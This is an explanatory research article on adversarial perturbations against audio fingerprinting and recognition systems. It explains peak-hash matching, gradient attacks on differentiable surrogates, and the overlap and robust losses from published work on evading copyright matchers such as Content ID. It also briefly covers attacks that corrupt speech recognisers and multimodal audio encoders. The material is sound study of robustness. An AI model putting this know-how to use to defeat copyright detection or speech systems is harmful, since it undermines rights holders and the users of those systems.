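# Transferability of adversarial attacks on audio and spectrogram recognition systems

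## How audio matchers work and what a transferred attack is

Audio recognition systems identify something about a recording, such as the title of a song, the kind of sound, the words spoken, or the person speaking. An adversarial attack adds a small signal, called a perturbation, computed to change the system's output while leaving the recording sounding much the same to a listener. Attackers usually compute the perturbation on a system they can inspect. Transferability is the extent to which it also works on systems they can't inspect.

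An attack computed against one audio matcher often fails against another. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared several programs that identify recordings, including CLAP, a neural network that turns a clip into a list of numbers describing its content, and Chromaprint, an open-source program that reduces a clip to a string of bits. Given a ten-second excerpt of a song, CLAP ranked the right track first 96% of the time and Chromaprint always did. The researchers then computed perturbations against CLAP for 60 tracks. CLAP could no longer match any of them, even when the perturbation had about a twenty-thousandth of the recording's power, but Chromaprint still matched all 60 at every perturbation loudness tested.

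*SoundBreak* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that combine sound with other kinds of input. Perturbations aimed at the audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, succeeded 89% of the time on a question-answering benchmark but had little effect on models with other encoders.

Still, perturbations sometimes transfer very well. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public speech recognisers and ruined the transcripts of systems fine-tuned from those recognisers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) evaded two commercial services with an attack on music that moves the spectrogram's peaks. Whether a perturbation transfers depends a good deal on what information each system keeps from the recording.

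### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers (samples) that trace the air pressure at a microphone thousands of times a second. Many recognisers begin by converting this list into a picture of which frequencies sound when. The short-time Fourier transform does the conversion. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame:

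$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w(n)\,x(mH+n)\,e^{-i2\pi kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the waveform, $m$ the frame number, $k$ the frequency bin number, $N$ the frame length in samples, $H$ the step from one frame to the next, and $w$ a weighting that fades each frame in and out. The magnitudes $|X(m,k)|$ form the spectrogram, a grid with time running across and frequency running up that shows how strong each frequency is in each short slice of the recording.

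A larger frame length $N$ separates frequencies that are close together but blurs the time at which they sounded. Chromaprint converts audio to 11,025 samples a second and uses frames of 4,096 samples, or 0.371 seconds, which overlap by two thirds (*How does Chromaprint work?*, 2011). Its frequency bins are therefore about 2.7 Hz apart, and a new column starts roughly every eighth of a second. Other systems use other values, so two systems that both use a spectrogram may start from rather different grids.

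### Peaks, bands and embeddings

A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording, which a system compares with a database to identify the recording. It has to stay similar despite compression, poor microphones and background noise, but differ enough between tracks to distinguish millions of them.

*An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) describes the method behind the song-naming service Shazam. The method keeps only the peaks of a spectrogram, which are cells at least as loud as every other cell in a set window around them. It selects peaks that cover the recording fairly evenly, favours the loudest in each neighbourhood, and then discards their loudness, leaving a scatter of points like a star chart. Noise adds stray points and hides some real ones, but many of the rest stay where they were, and turning up the bass or treble rarely moves a peak.

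A single point is weak evidence. On a frequency axis of 1,024 bins it carries at most 10 bits of information, and a large database holds vast numbers of points at any given frequency. Wang therefore joined points in pairs. The program takes a peak as an anchor, pairs it with several others in a nearby target zone, and stores for each pair two frequencies and the time between them:

$$h=(f_1,\;f_2,\;t_2-t_1)$$

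This hash fits into a 32-bit number. Because it records the time between the two peaks rather than their position in the song, an excerpt produces the same hashes as the matching part of the full track. At 10 bits for each of the three values, a pair carries 30 bits, which makes each lookup about a million times more specific than one using a single 10-bit peak.

Pairing has a price: a hash survives only if both of its peaks do. If each peak survives with probability $p$, a hash survives with probability of about $p^2$, so losing half the peaks means losing three quarters of the hashes. Wang made up for this by giving each anchor several partners. With $F$ partners, the chance that an anchor survives along with at least one of them is

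$$p\,[1-(1-p)^F]$$

For $F=10$ and $p=0.5$ this is almost exactly 0.5, about the same as for a single peak. At $p=0.1$ it drops to 0.065, a noticeable but tolerable loss. Wang estimated that the method uses about ten times the storage and makes search about ten thousand times faster.

One shared hash is not enough to identify a song, since the same pair of frequencies turns up by chance in unrelated songs. The program therefore also compares timing. For every hash that the query shares with a database track, it subtracts the hash's time in the query from its time in the track. If the query is an excerpt that begins 62 seconds into the song, many hashes give an offset of 62 seconds, while chance matches give scattered offsets. The track's score is the number of hashes that agree on one offset. To set the threshold for a match, Wang collected the scores of non-matching tracks and chose the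 score that gave an acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%.

This rule tolerates enormous damage. With a heavily corrupted 15-second sample, Wang reported, a match needs only 1 to 2% of the hashes to survive. Wang also mixed pub noise into excerpts and searched for them among 10,000 tracks. The natural measure of such noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power $P_x$ of the recording with the power $P_\delta$ of whatever someone has added to it:

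$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

At 20 dB the added signal has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power. The recognition rate for 15-second excerpts fell to 50% only at about −9 dB, where the noise had eight times the power of the music. For 5-second excerpts, it fell to 50% at −3 dB.

Chromaprint measures energy in bands rather than individual peaks. It folds all octaves together, which reduces each column of the spectrogram to twelve values, one for each note of the scale. A window 16 columns wide then slides along the reduced spectrogram, and Chromaprint applies 16 filters at each position. Each filter adds up the energy in some areas of the window, subtracts the energy in others, and rounds the difference to one of four levels. The 16 two-bit results form a 32-bit number for each position. To compare two recordings,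 a program calculates the bit error rate, which is the share of bits that differ, so matching is approximate. A perturbation has to shift the total energy over a whole area to flip even one bit, which is probably part of why the attack on CLAP did not harm Chromaprint.

In a lecture on music signal processing, Ellis (2013) contrasted fuzzy matching of local features with matching of peaks, and called peak matching "highly tolerant of added noise". The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues supports this in one severe case. When they mixed in other music as loud as the track itself, Chromaprint ranked the right track first 27% of the time, while audfprint, an open-source program that matches peaks much as Wang's does, did so 88% of the time. The exact figures depend on which background music the tester chooses.

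Newer systems leave the choice of features to training. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, built a network, NMFP, that turns each second of audio into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space. During training the network receives a clean segment $a$, a copy $p$ of the same segment with added noise and room echo, and a segment $n$ from another track. It learns by reducing the triplet loss:

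$$L=\max\left(0,\;\|a-p\|^2-\|a-n\|^2+m\right)$$

The loss reaches zero once the degraded copy is closer to the original than the non-matching segment is, by at least the margin $m$, which the researchers set to 0.5. To identify a recording, the program finds the 20 nearest stored segments for each segment of the query and then compares whole sequences by their average similarity. NMFP identified the right track 95.6% of the time when given ten seconds of artificially degraded music and a database of 95,163 tracks. The rate was 84.6% on microphone recordings from bars, nightclubs and concert halls.

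Learned fingerprints can also be built from a network already trained on music. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) adapted such a network in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*. Their system averaged 88% across eleven kinds of distortion, compared with 49% for a Shazam-like baseline. CLAP also produces embeddings, but they capture a recording's content more than its identity.

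Other audio recognisers differ from these matchers mainly in what they return. A sound classifier scores every label on a fixed list, such as "siren" or "dog bark". A speech recogniser produces a sequence of words or word fragments; OpenAI's Whisper picks each one from a vocabulary of more than 50,000. A speaker recogniser identifies the speaker or determines whether two recordings contain the same voice.

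A transcript can be slightly wrong or hopelessly wrong, so researchers grade speech recognisers by word error rate (WER). It is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+I+D}{N_{\text{words}}}$$

The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. If someone says four words and the recogniser prints ten, all wrong, there are four substitutions and six insertions, which gives a WER of 250%.

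### Computing a perturbation

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the system receives $x+\delta$. The budget is the largest perturbation allowed. When it caps the change to any single sample, its symbol is $\varepsilon$, and the condition is $|\delta_n|\le\varepsilon$ for every sample $n$. Other researchers set a minimum SNR, and one kind of limit can stand in for the other. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 dB and enforce it with

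$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{P_x}{10^{27/10}}}$$

If no sample changes by more than this, the perturbation cannot have more than about 1/500 of the recording's power. In amplitude, that is about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level, so the limit is lower for a quiet recording than for a loud one. Neither limit directly measures what people can hear.

To find a good $\delta$ within the budget, the attacker needs a loss function $\ell$, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the waveform shows, for every sample, whether nudging it up or down would raise the loss. A gradient attack follows those directions in small steps. The standard version, projected gradient descent, repeats

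$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t;y)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $\eta$ is the size of a step, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls any sample that has strayed too far back inside the budget. (For a loss that should shrink, as in the attack on music matching, the step goes the other way.)

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a specific output chosen in advance. With a song matcher, an untargeted attacker wants the original track to go unrecognised, and a targeted attacker wants the recording to match a specific other track.

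All this requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires access to the system's internals. An attacker without that access can develop the attack on a surrogate, a model whose internals are available, and hope it also works on the target system.

### Transfer, and what passes for it

Let $f_s$ be the surrogate and $f_t$ the target system, and suppose that the target gives the correct output $y$ for the clean recording. The attacker computes $\delta$ from the recording, the desired result and $f_s$ alone, keeps within the budget, and then plays no further part. An untargeted perturbation transfers if

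$$f_t(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f_t(x+\delta)\neq y$$

A targeted attack transfers only if $f_t(x+\delta)$ is the output the attacker chose beforehand. For speech, the untargeted condition is too easy to meet, because one wrong word would satisfy it. Nafez and colleagues instead require the target model's WER to be much higher on $x+\delta$ than on $x$, though they don't specify how much higher. They also don't allow the attacker to query the target model while building the perturbation.

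*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested a transferred attack with Whisper-small as the surrogate. The researchers produced adversarial audio on that model, then gave the same audio to a smaller and a larger Whisper model and to recognisers with a different architecture. People who transcribed the audio had a word error rate (WER) of 5.47%, so the machines' errors cannot be explained by unintelligible speech.

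Three other effects can look like transfer. One is that an attacker who can submit recordings to the target may use its answers to improve the perturbation by trial and error. Success then shows how much the target's answers reveal, but gives little evidence about whether two systems share a weakness. This is not always easy to distinguish from transfer. Saadatpanah and colleagues computed their perturbations only on a surrogate, but they had to raise $\varepsilon$ before YouTube's matcher missed the songs, so the target's answers influenced the size they chose.

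Playing an attack through a loudspeaker poses a separate problem from transfer. The loudspeaker, room and microphone alter the signal, even if the recogniser is the one the attacker worked on. In transfer, the signal arrives intact at a different recogniser. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, discusses both problems under the heading of transferability, but the attack it gives as an example, PhyTalker, handles them separately. PhyTalker corrects for distortion by devices and surroundings, and it uses several models at once so that the perturbation will carry over to others.

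Any recogniser fails if the added signal is loud enough, regardless of which model it was computed on. In the 60-track experiment, with the loudest perturbations (a target of 20 dB), audfprint lost 12% of its matches and the ISCC Audio-Code, a standardised fingerprint built on Chromaprint, lost 27%. At 40 dB the losses were 0% and 3%. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the added signal acting as noise. One can check this explanation by testing the same recogniser with random noise of equal size added instead, and counting only the attack's damage beyond what the random noise causes.

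A computed perturbation can be far more effective than random noise because perturbations with the same $\varepsilon$ can change a spectrogram by very different amounts. Take a frame of 4,096 samples with no fading at its edges. Noise that jumps at random between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ spreads over all frequencies and adds a typical magnitude of $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}=64\varepsilon$ to each cell. A steady tone of amplitude $\varepsilon$, tuned to one bin, adds $\varepsilon N/2=2{,}048\varepsilon$ to that cell, 32 times as much, with half the power. Real attacks are not single tones, but they can also concentrate their effect. Against the two commercial services, random noise needed an $\varepsilon$ three to four times as large as the perturbations of Saadatpanah and colleagues.

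### Matching uploads

Copyright matching uses much the same methods as a song-naming app, but under different conditions. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with material that rights holders have submitted. It made over 2.2 billion claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them.

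The most convenient difference for the attacker is that the audio doesn't have to be played aloud. The file goes straight to the server, so the perturbation doesn't pass through a microphone, though the platform may still re-encode it.

Song-identification apps and copyright matchers also differ in how they handle recordings that match nothing. Someone using an app to name a song is almost certainly hearing a known one, so the app can treat the task as closed-set, meaning that it assumes the answer is in the database. A wrong guess does no harm. Copyright matching is open-set. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that nearly all uploads contain no protected material, and the system must not flag these. A false match harms the uploader. Google's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that rights holders most often choose to monetise music they have claimed, and that YouTube blocks one- to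 three-minute Shorts for as long as a claim on them is active.

The risk of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If a query has an average probability $p$ of falsely matching any one entry, it produces $Np$ false matches on average among $N$ entries. With ten million entries, keeping the chance of a false match below 1% requires an average $p$ of at most one in a billion. Operators therefore set conservative thresholds, so true matches with low scores go unreported.

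The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues shows how many correct matches are lost when a match must clear a threshold. They put recordings through 20 ordinary distortions and scored each program on how often it ranked the right track first, and on how often that track also cleared a threshold chosen so that about 1% of unregistered recordings would match something.

| Program | Right track ranked first | Right track first and above threshold |
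|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| audfprint | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| Chromaprint | 80.5% | 70.4% |
| CLAP | 70.7% | 38.6% |

The ranking of the programs may not be reliable, since NMFP may have trained on some of the test music. The gap between the columns matters more here. In the left-hand column, a perturbation has to make another track score higher than the correct one, while in the right-hand column it only has to push the correct track's score below the threshold. For CLAP and audfprint, ordinary distortion had already done that to many recordings.

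However, a conservative threshold gives the attacker only limited help. The University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, the researchers' summary of their 2019 work, notes that the number of hashes needed for a match depends on how the developers trade missed songs against false alarms. By Wang's figures, that number can be very small. A perturbation that destroys 90% of a song's hashes still leaves 10%, at least five times the share that Wang found sufficient for a 15-second sample.

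## Why a one-bin shift of a spectrogram peak does not transfer

A gradient-based attack on a song matcher requires a differentiable version of the matcher. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore rewrote the first half of Wang's method, which turns a waveform into a map of peaks, as a small convolutional network. Its layers slide the same filters along the whole signal, which suits fingerprinting because a passage should produce the same peaks wherever in the song an excerpt begins. A formula sets every filter, so the network needs no training.

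### The surrogate, layer by layer

The waveform first passes through a single smoothing filter with the shape of a Hann window, a smooth bump:

$$f_1(n)=\frac{\sin^2(\pi n/N_1)}{\sum_{i=0}^{N_1}\sin^2(\pi i/N_1)}$$

Each output sample is a weighted average of nearby input samples. The weights are largest in the middle of the filter, fall to zero at its ends and add up to one. The averaging damps abrupt jumps that an optimiser might otherwise introduce into the waveform.

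The next layer is the short-time Fourier transform, written as a bank of filters with one filter for each frequency bin $k$:

$$f_2(k,n)=e^{-i2\pi kn/N_2}$$

The absolute values of the outputs are the spectrogram's magnitudes, which Saadatpanah and colleagues write as $\phi(x)$. The formula uses no weighting to fade a frame at its edges, which helps with the worked example below.

Max pooling then replaces each cell of the spectrogram with the largest value in a square window around it. A cell that already held the largest value keeps it, so comparing the grid before and after pooling reveals the peaks:

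$$\psi(i;x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi(i;x)=\mathrm{maxpool}(\phi(x))_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result, $\psi(x)$, is a grid of ones and zeros, called the peak map, that serves as the surrogate's fingerprint. The AudioLabs notebook *Audio Identification*, which teaches Wang's method, finds peaks the same way but also requires a minimum magnitude. Without one, every cell in a silent passage counts as a peak, because its value is zero, the same as its neighbors'.

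The surrogate finds peaks but doesn't pair them, search a database or check timing. An attack on it can therefore only move peaks, which may not make the later stages of a real matcher fail.

### The overlap loss

The attacker now needs a number that says how much of the old fingerprint remains. Counting the peaks that two recordings $x$ and $y$ share would be the obvious choice. But that count changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimiser no direction. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore weighted each shared peak by its magnitude:

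$$J(x,y)=|\phi(x)\cdot\psi(x)\cdot\psi(y)|$$

The products are computed cell by cell, and the bars denote the sum of the results. Here $x$ is the recording under attack and $y$ is the reference, which in practice is the original song, so the attacker minimises $J(x+\delta,x)$.

The factor $\psi(y)$ marks the cells where the original had peaks, and it stays fixed throughout the attack. The factor $\psi(x)$ drops a cell from the sum once the altered recording has no peak there. Only $\phi(x)$ gives a usable gradient, by making the loss fall as a shared peak gets quieter. The optimiser keeps lowering the peak until a neighbouring cell is louder, and the original cell's contribution then drops to zero.

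Because of the magnitude factor, turning the whole recording down by 10% lowers this overlap loss by 10% without moving any peaks. A falling loss therefore does not prove that the fingerprint is changing, although a loss of zero does mean that no peak with any energy remains in its old cell.

Consider five neighbouring frequency bins in one frame, with a pooling window that reaches one bin to either side:

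| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original magnitude | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original peak map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered magnitude | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Altered peak map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is 5 before the change. Afterwards, bin 3 contributes $4.4\times0\times1$ and bin 4 contributes $4.6\times1\times0$, so the loss is zero, even though the recording still has a peak right beside the old one and nearly as strong.

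The sound's frequency has moved much less than one bin. When a steady tone falls between two bins, in a frame that isn't faded at its edges, the magnitudes in those bins are inversely proportional to their distances from the tone. Magnitudes of 5 and 4 put the tone 4/9, or 0.44, of the way from bin 3 to bin 4. Magnitudes of 4.4 and 4.6 put it 0.51 of the way. The apparent frequency has moved only about a fifteenth of a bin, but it has crossed the halfway point, so the peak in the map moves a whole bin, from 3 to 4.

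### The same change on other grids

Suppose a matcher has bins twice as wide, and approximate each wide bin as the sum of two narrow ones, ignoring phase. If the matcher joins bins 3 and 4, their total is 9 both before and after the change. If it joins 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the totals go from 7 and 5 to 6.4 and 5.6, and the lower pair still has the larger total. The peak stays where it was in both cases.

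A different frame length has a similar effect. Ellis's *AUDFPRINT* documents a matcher that uses 512-sample frames at 11,025 samples a second, so its bins are 21.5 Hz wide. A surrogate with 4,096-sample frames at the same sampling rate would have 2.7 Hz bins. Even a tone that actually moved by one of those narrow bins would change bins in audfprint only about one time in eight, and a tone that moved by a fifteenth of a narrow bin would do so about one time in 120.

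The reverse case, with short frames in the surrogate and long ones in the target, is harder to predict. A shift of a fifteenth of a wide bin is about half of a bin one-eighth as wide, so the peak might well move. But long frames also separate sounds that short frames blend together, so the original tone could stay where it was, next to a weaker one that the attacker added.

Some matchers also accept near misses. AudioLabs widens each peak to a block of three by three cells before comparing two maps, so the new peak at bin 4 covers bins 3 to 5 and still matches the old one. The widening allows for ordinary degradation, since noise, talking or heavy compression sometimes moved the peaks of the Beatles' "Act Naturally" slightly. *Panako 2.0* (Six, 2021) explains that when a query and its original are out of step by about half a cell, energy spreads into neighbouring cells and causes one-cell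 errors in both time and frequency. Panako, an open-source matcher, therefore divides the frequency differences in its hashes by four and ignores the last bits of each hash during a search. A one-bin shift will often leave the stored numbers unchanged.

audfprint has no such tolerance in frequency. It packs each pair of peaks into a 20-bit number and then looks up exactly that number. If an attacker moves a peak by one bin on audfprint's own grid, every hash that contains the peak changes. What protects it from a shift computed elsewhere is mostly that its grid differs. Ellis did add some protection against misaligned frames in time. By default, the older version of the program runs each query four times, moving the recording by a quarter of a frame each time.

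### Results on the surrogate itself

When the attacker knows the grid, the overlap loss works very well. Saadatpanah and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be to remove most of the fingerprint of their own model, with signals scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Hashes removed | Largest change to a sample ($\ell_\infty$) | Reported $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.023 | 0.005 |
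| 99% | 0.038 | 0.006 |

For a signal that fills the scale, 0.012 is 1.2% of its full range. Saadatpanah and colleagues describe the perturbations as unnoticeable to people but report no listening test.

The $\ell_2$ column needs some interpretation. The ordinary $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and it can't be smaller than the largest single change. Here it is smaller in every row, so the figures must be averages per sample, most likely root-mean-square values:

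$$\delta_{\mathrm{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2}$$

On that reading, the average change is a third of the largest at 90% removal and about a sixth at 99%, because the largest change triples while the average rises by half. Removing the last few peaks seems to require strong changes in a few places, with little extra perturbation elsewhere.

"Hashes" is also imprecise here. The network has no pairing step, so the percentages presumably count peaks. If so, a pair matcher that shares the surrogate's grid would lose an even larger share of its hashes, because removing 90% of the peaks would leave only about 1% of the pairs.

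### The case for brittleness

Saadatpanah and colleagues call attacks with the overlap loss "extremely brittle" and say that they do not transfer well, because an optimiser can minimise the loss by moving peaks "by just one pixel" (one cell). They do not report a test of this, and their attacks on the two commercial services used a different objective, the robust loss, which pushes new peaks outside a neighbourhood of the old ones. The claim about the overlap loss therefore rests on an argument, each premise of which needs checking.

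One premise is that the optimiser makes the smallest change that succeeds. In the five-bin example, making bin 4 overtake bin 3 requires changing each by slightly more than 0.5, while moving the peak two bins, to bin 5, requires changes of slightly more than 2. Both bring the loss to zero, so nothing in the objective favours the larger move. Once the loss is zero, its gradient is also zero, so the attack stops even if most of the budget is left. This is only a tendency, because gradient methods take finite steps and can overshoot, and each change to the waveform affects several neighbouring cells, so the attacker cannot set them independently.

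The argument also assumes that the smallest change that works lies at the surrogate's own cell boundaries. That is clearly true of a tone near the midpoint between two bins, as in the example, but less clear for a tone at the exact centre of a bin. In a frame without fading, a centred tone puts no energy into the neighbouring bins, so the attacker has to supply all the energy in a neighbouring bin and move the apparent frequency by half a bin. To remove 90% of the peaks, the attack must have dealt with many such tones. If tones fall at random within bins, the average distance to the nearest boundary is a quarter of a bin, so the typical shift is larger than the example suggests but still well short of a whole bin.

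Finally, other systems have to place their boundaries elsewhere, and there is good evidence that many do. AudioLabs lists the frame length, the step between frames and the size of the peak neighbourhood among the settings a designer has to adjust. Six uses a transform whose bins grow wider in proportion to frequency. *PeakNetFP* (Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues, 2025) takes its peaks from a mel spectrogram, which spaces its bins roughly as people perceive pitch, and feeds the 256 strongest in each second to a neural network. After training on recordings with altered tempo, the network ranked the right track first more than 90% of the time for stretching factors from 50% to 200%. Changes of that size move many peaks by far more than one cell, although in an orderly way.

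Programs with the same frame length may still pick different peaks. Akesbi, Desblancs and Martin (2023), in *Music Augmentation and Denoising For Peak-Based Audio Fingerprinting*, ran audfprint and Dejavu, another open-source version of Wang's method, with frames of 512 samples and steps of 256, but the two programs computed magnitudes slightly differently and used different rules to select peaks.

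Suppose the target's bins are as wide as the surrogate's but their boundaries fall at unrelated places. A tone that moves by a quarter of a bin then crosses one of the target's boundaries about one time in four, so an attack that used such shifts to move every peak into a new bin in the surrogate would leave about three-quarters of them in their original bins in the target. This estimate is at best an order-of-magnitude guide because it treats music as a set of separate steady tones and considers only frequency.

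### Whether fragile pairs rescue the attack

A matcher that works with pairs of peaks may fail to identify a song even when three-quarters of the peaks survive. If a share $p$ of the peaks survives independently, Wang's rule leaves about $p^2$ of the pairs, or 56% here. An attack that transfers poorly when measured by peaks could therefore transfer better when measured by pairs. Whether this hides the song depends on how many pairs the matcher needs.

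It needs very few. Ellis, in *Robust Landmark-Based Audio Fingerprinting*, found that about five matching pairs with the same relative timing are normally sufficient, because chance agreements are so rare. *Landmark-based audio fingerprinting*, the guide to the current version of audfprint, gives a default of 20 hashes a second and a minimum of five matching ones. A 30-second clip then has about 600 hashes. The lecture slides by Ellis (2013), in *Audio Fingerprinting*, use a binomial calculation to find how often too few survive. For a five-second query with 100 hashes, of which a tenth survive, a matcher that requires six will miss about 6% of true matches. The same calculation for the 30-second clip gives:

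| Peaks still in place | Expected surviving hashes | Chance of fewer than six |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 338 | practically zero |
| 20% | 24 | under 0.001% |
| 15% | 13.5 | under 1% |
| 10% | 6 | 44% |
| 5% | 1.5 | over 99% |

The attack has to dislodge about 90% of the target's peaks to have an even chance of hiding the song, and a few percentage points either way change that chance greatly. A shift that dislodges only a quarter of the peaks is therefore far too weak.

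However, the table assumes that a clean copy would reproduce all 600 hashes, and real queries can start with far fewer. In a test with the older version of audfprint, which stores fewer hashes by default, Ellis matched a 225-second query at its original speed, and only 340 hashes agreed with the reference in timing. At that rate, a 30-second clip would start with about 45 matching hashes. Dislodging 64% of the peaks would reduce the expected number to six. Dislodging a quarter would leave about 25, still four times as many as needed.

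Assuming independence probably makes pairs look too fragile. If an attack removed the peaks in only one half of a clip, $p$ would be 0.5, but almost half of the pairs would survive instead of the quarter that independence predicts, because the two peaks of a pair lie close together in time. Pairs that share a peak also fail together, so the number of survivors is less predictable than a binomial calculation implies.

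Measurements under ordinary noise are broadly consistent with the arithmetic. Akesbi and colleagues simulated music playing through a loudspeaker in a noisy room and recorded on a phone. Only 23.8% of the original peaks kept their exact coordinates in audfprint, and 24.5% did in Dejavu. Squaring the first figure gives a pair survival rate of 5.7%, or about 11 hashes in ten seconds and three or four in three seconds. With 4,888 tracks in the database, audfprint identified 79.3% of the ten-second noisy clips and 43.3% of the three-second ones, while Dejavu identified 57.5% and 30.4%. So the fragility of pairs does lower identification rates, especially for short clips, but it took the loss of three-quarters of the peaks to lower them this far.

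Ellis's resampling of the 225-second query by 0.1% is a closer analogue of a tiny frequency shift. It moved a peak at 1,000 Hz by 1 Hz, about a twentieth of an audfprint bin. The number of hashes in common with the reference fell only 8%, from 579 to 534. The number that also agreed in timing fell much further, from 340 to 127, mainly because small timing errors added up over nearly four minutes. A perturbation that moves peaks without changing the song's speed would not cause those timing errors.

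The argument that a one-bin shift is brittle therefore holds fairly well for a target with a different grid, even one that matches pairs of peaks. It may not hold for a target that has the same frame length and peak rule and uses exact hashes. Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that the song-identification service AudioTag might resemble their surrogate, because relatively small perturbations fooled it, but those perturbations were made with the robust loss. A direct test would run both losses with the same budget against an open matcher such as audfprint, set first to the surrogate's frame length and then to several others.

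## A loss that moves peaks out of their old neighbourhoods

The overlap loss falls to zero once a peak has left its cell, even if it has only moved to the next one. Saadatpanah and colleagues wanted perturbations that would also work on other matchers, so they designed a second objective, the robust loss. This loss reaches zero only when a clearly louder cell has appeared at some distance from each old peak.

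### Two windows and a margin

Take a cell $i$ where the original song has a peak, and compute two maxima around it in the spectrogram of the altered recording $x$:

$$W_i=\max_{|j|\le w_1}\phi(i+j;x),\qquad N_i=\max_{|j|\le w_2}\phi(i+j;x)$$

The wide maximum $W_i$ is taken over every cell within $w_1$ of the old peak, and the narrow maximum $N_i$ over every cell within the smaller distance $w_2$. Both windows are squares in time and frequency. Since the wide window contains the narrow one, $W_i$ is never smaller than $N_i$. If the two are equal, the loudest cell in the wide window is still close to the old peak, and if $W_i$ is larger, that cell lies outside the narrow window.

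The robust loss, equation 4 of the copyright-detection paper, turns this comparison into a penalty and adds up the penalties for all the old peaks:

$$J(x,y)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c-(W_i-N_i)\big)\,\psi(i;y)$$

The factor $\psi(i;y)$ limits the sum to cells where the reference $y$, again the original song, has a peak. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The penalty disappears when the wide maximum exceeds the narrow one by at least the margin $c$.

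Suppose $w_1=3$, $w_2=1$ and $c=1$. The table shows seven neighbouring frequency bins in one frame. The old peak is at bin 0, and no bin beyond these seven is louder than 1.

| | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Wide max. | Narrow max. | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Peak moves one bin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 |
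| Two bins, lead of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two bins, lead of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Three bins, lead of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The one-bin shift in the second row, which brought the overlap loss to zero, still gets the full penalty. The loudest cell is inside both windows, so the two maxima are equal. The penalty begins to fall only when a cell two or three bins away becomes the loudest, and it reaches zero when that cell leads by 1.

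Until then the loss is flat, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore replaced both maxima with a smoothed maximum, a weighted average that passes gradients to every cell.

The margin $c$ must be positive. With $c=0$, the number inside the ReLU could never be positive, so the loss would be zero even for the untouched song. The ReLU keeps the attack from lowering the loss by working further on peaks it has already dealt with. For example, with $c=1$, a lead of 10 near one old peak and no lead near another would give penalties of −9 and 1 without the ReLU. Their total of −8 is lower than the total of zero from a lead of 1 near each peak, so the optimiser would favour the uneven result. With the ReLU, the uneven result has a loss of 1 and the even one has a loss of zero, so the optimiser can lower the loss only by working on the peak that remains.

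Before the attack, every old peak is the loudest cell in its wide window, because Saadatpanah and colleagues use the same $w_1$ to pick peaks. A song with $P$ peaks therefore starts with a loss of $cP$, the largest value possible. At any later point, a loss of $J$ means that at least $J/c$ old peaks still lack the required lead, since no peak can add more than $c$.

Turning down the whole recording lowers the overlap loss but not this one, because both maxima shrink in proportion. Their difference stays at zero, so every peak keeps its full penalty.

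The robust loss gives a faint peak as much weight as a strong one, even though many matchers favour the strong ones. The margin is also in the same units as the magnitudes, so its size in decibels depends on the level. A lead of 1 is only 0.17 dB over a level of 50, but 3.5 dB over a level of 2. Digital silence is a bigger problem, because every silent cell counts as a peak and adds $c$ to the robust loss. The attacker can reduce the loss there only by adding sound. The overlap loss ignores these cells.

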